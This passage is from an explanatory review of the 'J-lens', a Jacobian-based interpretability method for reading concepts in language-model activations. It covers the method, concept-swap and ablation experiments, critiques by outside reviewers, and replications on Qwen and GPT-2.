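where a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ₁ is the consistency of the effect across later tokens, and ρ₂ is its consistency across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. In the example, p has a = 1.5 and ρ₂ = 1, while q has a = 3 and ρ₂ = 0. The lens therefore favors lasting properties, such as the topic of a document, over those that change from word to word. In four open models, the directions that the J-lens ranked highest were more consistent than random ones.

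The "later" tokens probably come only a little later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, conclude from their own analysis that the lens mostly predicts a few concepts over a short horizon. Ostrow and colleagues object to part of the mathematics. It assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, but real activations have extreme outliers.

### Many vectors, few at a time

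Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of the matrix WJ. The token's score is the activation's dot product with this vector, apart from the rescaling. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and in the middle layers they span most of the space. Projecting the activation onto their span would therefore keep nearly all of it. The subspace for logical validity, by contrast, has only two dimensions.

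The J-space, as the researchers call it, is a smaller set. It contains every sum of at most k of the vectors, each with a weight of zero or more. They usually set k to 25 or less. For example, three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, span the whole plane, but with k = 1 the J-space is just three rays. Adding nonzero points from two different rays gives a point outside all three, so the J-space is not a subspace, which would contain all such sums. With k = 2, it would fill the plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, combinations of at most 25 vectors leave out almost all points.

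The researchers found the J-space part of an activation by searching for the vectors whose weighted sum came closest to the activation. They estimated how many vectors are in use at once by adding them one at a time until another vector improved the fit no more than a random one would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random vectors explained.

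The J-space can be important even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, because the three factors in their product do not depend on the variance. The J-space also holds only a minority of the features that other methods find. After excluding latents that trigger the next token, the researchers found that at most about 15 percent of sparse autoencoder latents lined up with a few J-lens vectors.

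Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the J-lens vectors as a subset of the model's feature directions, each labeled with a token. This description fits superposition but doesn't test it, because the number of vectors comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary, not from a count of features.

### Where it works and how much it holds

In the study, layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. In roughly the first third, the lens returns mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows words related to the topic or the task, and the same word often stays near the top over many tokens. In the last few layers, it shows the next output token instead.

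These boundaries could be artifacts of the lens, so the researchers also looked for a boundary without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. As they changed the proportions, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also found that the J-lens vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, are arranged one way in the early layers and another way in the late ones, even when the Jacobians came from a single prompt.

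Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and counted how many appeared among the top 25 tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the earlier words appeared in at least one middle layer, but only one or two appeared in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals that came later in the list. When the list changed to colors, the animals disappeared within a few words. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that many of the 25 vectors are facets of one object or scene.

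Some contents also interfere with each other. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things. Two unrelated concepts shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the result of a calculation rarely did. Where one appeared, the other was also present 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. The result appeared somewhere in the response in 95 percent of trials when the calculation was the only task, and in 72 percent when the model also had to think about a concept.

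### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. They measured how strongly an activation contains each of two J-lens vectors, swapped the two strengths, and left everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. If the vectors are orthogonal and the activation contains "soccer" at strength 3 and "rugby" at strength 0, the swap changes "soccer" to 0 and "rugby" to 3.

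In the first experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. After the swap, it said "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". This is not surprising, since the method selects vectors that make the model say words, so the researchers asked whether other directions that represent the same concept would work equally well. To get a vector for each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

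A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires first identifying the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept on 70 percent of 50 questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For another 90 questions, the researchers computed a vector for each intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it, and split it as before. The J-space part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

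| Part swapped | New item among top five answers (naming) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-lens readings at their original values so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space.

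The naming results are weaker than they look. The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so this scaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the rest. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution in an ordinary run. The zero in the last row was also nearly inevitable, because the concept is the answer. J-lens vectors nearly coincide with the output directions in the late layers, so holding the concept's readings fixed through to those layers would stop the model from saying the word, however it computed the answer.

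Two-step questions avoid the second problem because "spider" is not the answer, so the drop from 28 to 6 percent is the best evidence that the model reasons through the J-space part. But a concept's J-space part can contain several related words, and holding them all fixed might also block a word close to the answer.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers another explanation in his review. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals and reach "Paris" without first working out "France". Swapping "France" would then work only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". If so, swapping the answers should work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate concepts. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent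 earlier, which Nanda accepts as good evidence against this explanation.

Two other examples support this. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line of the couplet. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the second line changed from "Prepared to face the coming fight" to one ending in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. When Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 and finally 49, in the order the calculation requires.

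If a J-lens vector stands for a concept in general, different computations should be able to use the same one. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, then did the same with months, animals and number words. Standard-strength swaps produced the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials, and double-strength swaps in 101. At standard strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but only 34 of 144 with the other categories, and in none with number words. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words do not match the directions it uses for those numbers.

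Interventions also raise a more general worry. Ordinary activations lie near a curved surface in the space, and an intervention can move them along this surface or away from it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, much of the J-lens's power came from directions pointing away from the surface rather than along it. If J-lens vectors point partly off the surface, a swap could produce activations that no ordinary text would, and cause the kind of illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

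### Tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't

A model can use information that never appears in the J-space. One example is the count of characters in a line, which lies along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage with fixed line widths, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 tokens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

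In a related experiment, the lens showed "Spanish" for a Spanish passage whatever the task. The researchers swapped it for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the language was French when asked, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The researchers didn't make the swap at the passage's tokens, so the model could presumably still get the language from there when it wrote the continuation. The two kinds of task evidently draw on different sources, though the experiment doesn't show that continuing a text never depends on the J-space.

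In a broader test, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply blocking the model's output. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token usually stayed the same. Where it changed, the new prediction was often fluent but more generic, as if information about the topic or the historical setting were missing.

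Tests on 14 tasks gave similar results. Even the strongest ablation had little effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments or finding an answer in a passage. But with that ablation, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, trivia questions without answer options, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and deciphering.

The researchers divide these tasks into automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but the tasks also differ in what the model has to produce. In most of the unaffected tasks, it chooses among options or copies from a text, while in most of the affected ones it has to produce its own words. Removing vectors that promote words would make this harder even if no reasoning were involved. Recalling a fact for a trivia question does not obviously take more reasoning than recognizing it among four options.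 The results for grade-school math problems fit the researchers' view better. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. Writing out the steps requires more words, but it can spare the model from holding intermediate results in its activations.

The effect also depends on the layer. Given a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, the model had to name either the country described or any other country. Ablating the vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model name France about five times as often. Ablating it in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The vector therefore seems to help the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and prepare the model to say it in the later ones.

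### How a prompt changes the contents

Line lengths entered the J-space only when the question required them. In other experiments, instructions about what to think about changed the J-space's contents. In one, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top token in many layers was "orange", and some layers showed "thinking" or "imagery". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither number.

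The researchers told models to think about a concept, told them to ignore it, or gave them no instruction. The concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared in many trials when models were told to think about it, and larger models tended to do better. It appeared less often when models were told to ignore it, but still more often than with no instruction.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of mentioning the concept. When a prompt only mentioned the concept, the lens showed it in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it at about the same level as a mention. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced it well below that level, which is better evidence that instructions control what the lens shows. Counting characters on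 command was less reliable. Depending on the instruction's wording, 14 to 56 percent of Opus 4.5's top-ranked numbers were correct.

A question can bring a property's name into the J-space without containing that name. The model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to say which part of speech it would be. The next word had to be an adjective, and the model predicted one correctly. But "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about the part of speech, at three tokens of the passage. The same happened with verb tense, formality, British spelling and several other properties. In each case, the model's next-word prediction fit the property whether or not its name was in the J-space.

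A further experiment tested whether such changes affect the rest of the activation. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. At the tokens of the code, they measured how strongly "python" appeared in the lens and the reading of a Python probe from which they had removed the J-space part. The instruction raised the strength of "python" in the lens by several standard deviations but left the probe's reading almost unchanged, whereas real Python code raised that reading by three to six standard deviations. The same pattern held for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. Conversely, a real sentence in the past tense strongly activated its probe while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. So the model seems to keep a representation of what the text is, separate from the words it has available to describe it, and the instruction did not alter that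 representation.

The prompt selects a few vectors from a very large set. These vectors can stand for an answer, a topic, an intermediate result or a description of the task. The study did not identify what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

### Why tokens are only an approximation

Nanda regards the J-lens as an imperfect way to read a model's working memory, the intermediate results that many parts of the model can write and read. He expects such a memory to exist because models retrieve facts before it is clear which ones they will need. At the end of the name "Michael Jordan", for instance, a model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts. If many later computations may use "basketball", it makes sense to store it along one consistent direction. Some of those computations end with the model outputting the word, so an average over contexts should point toward that direction.

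But the contents of this memory need not match tokens in the vocabulary. Many tokenizers split 22 into two digits, so a model that has calculated 22 has no single token for it. Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts like this and to produce false positives. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. An imperfect vector removes only part of a concept, and strengthening the intervention to remove the rest also amplifies the vector's errors.

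Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues share this concern. For "photosynthesis", the lens can show only the fragment "phot". As a partial remedy, they averaged the activations just before a word would naturally appear and used the difference between this average and those for other words as the word's vector. This worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to a question about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". However, the new vectors sometimes showed the answer too early and missed the intermediate step.

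The researchers list other weaknesses. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present, but not how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers can't tell whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognize. They also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. The early layers may look empty because of a limit of the lens, since an averaged linear map is less likely to be accurate across so many layers. Finally, the researchers chose the boundary between the J-space's working layers and the final output layers partly after seeing the results.

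### Results in other models

Nanda worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 passages, since the original study had found that ten were almost as good as 1,000. The outcome was mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean |
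| Instructions to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in another language | Replicated |
| Recognizing typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result matters most, because two-step questions gave the best evidence for reasoning in Sonnet 4.5. In Qwen, swapping "France" might succeed only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs, and that the other failures might come from mistakes in the experiment or from a weaker model. So far, the replication supports the J-lens as a way of reading activations more than the claim that models reason through the J-space.

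It also produced a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens at ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. Steering against these tokens made the model miss more puns and rhymes, but removing them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

Researchers can try the lens on open models through Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, which uses the spider question as an example. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens in Minerva-7B. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the relevant content in four prompts where the logit lens didn't, and there were no prompts where only the logit lens showed it. In the early layers, each lens showed something the other didn't in a similar number of prompts (six and four),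 which looks like noise.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Computing the J-lens from more text made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still ranked it much higher.

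The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, though. On Sonnet 4.5, it was also worse at next-token prediction than the logit lens in most layers, but better at revealing unspoken intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 test included a fairer measure, based on the tokens one to five places ahead, and the J-lens did worse on that too. But the test didn't look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The two GPT-2 models have only 124 and 355 million parameters and may be too small to answer many two-step questions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied mainly large production models, and they don't know whether smaller ones have a weaker J-space or none.
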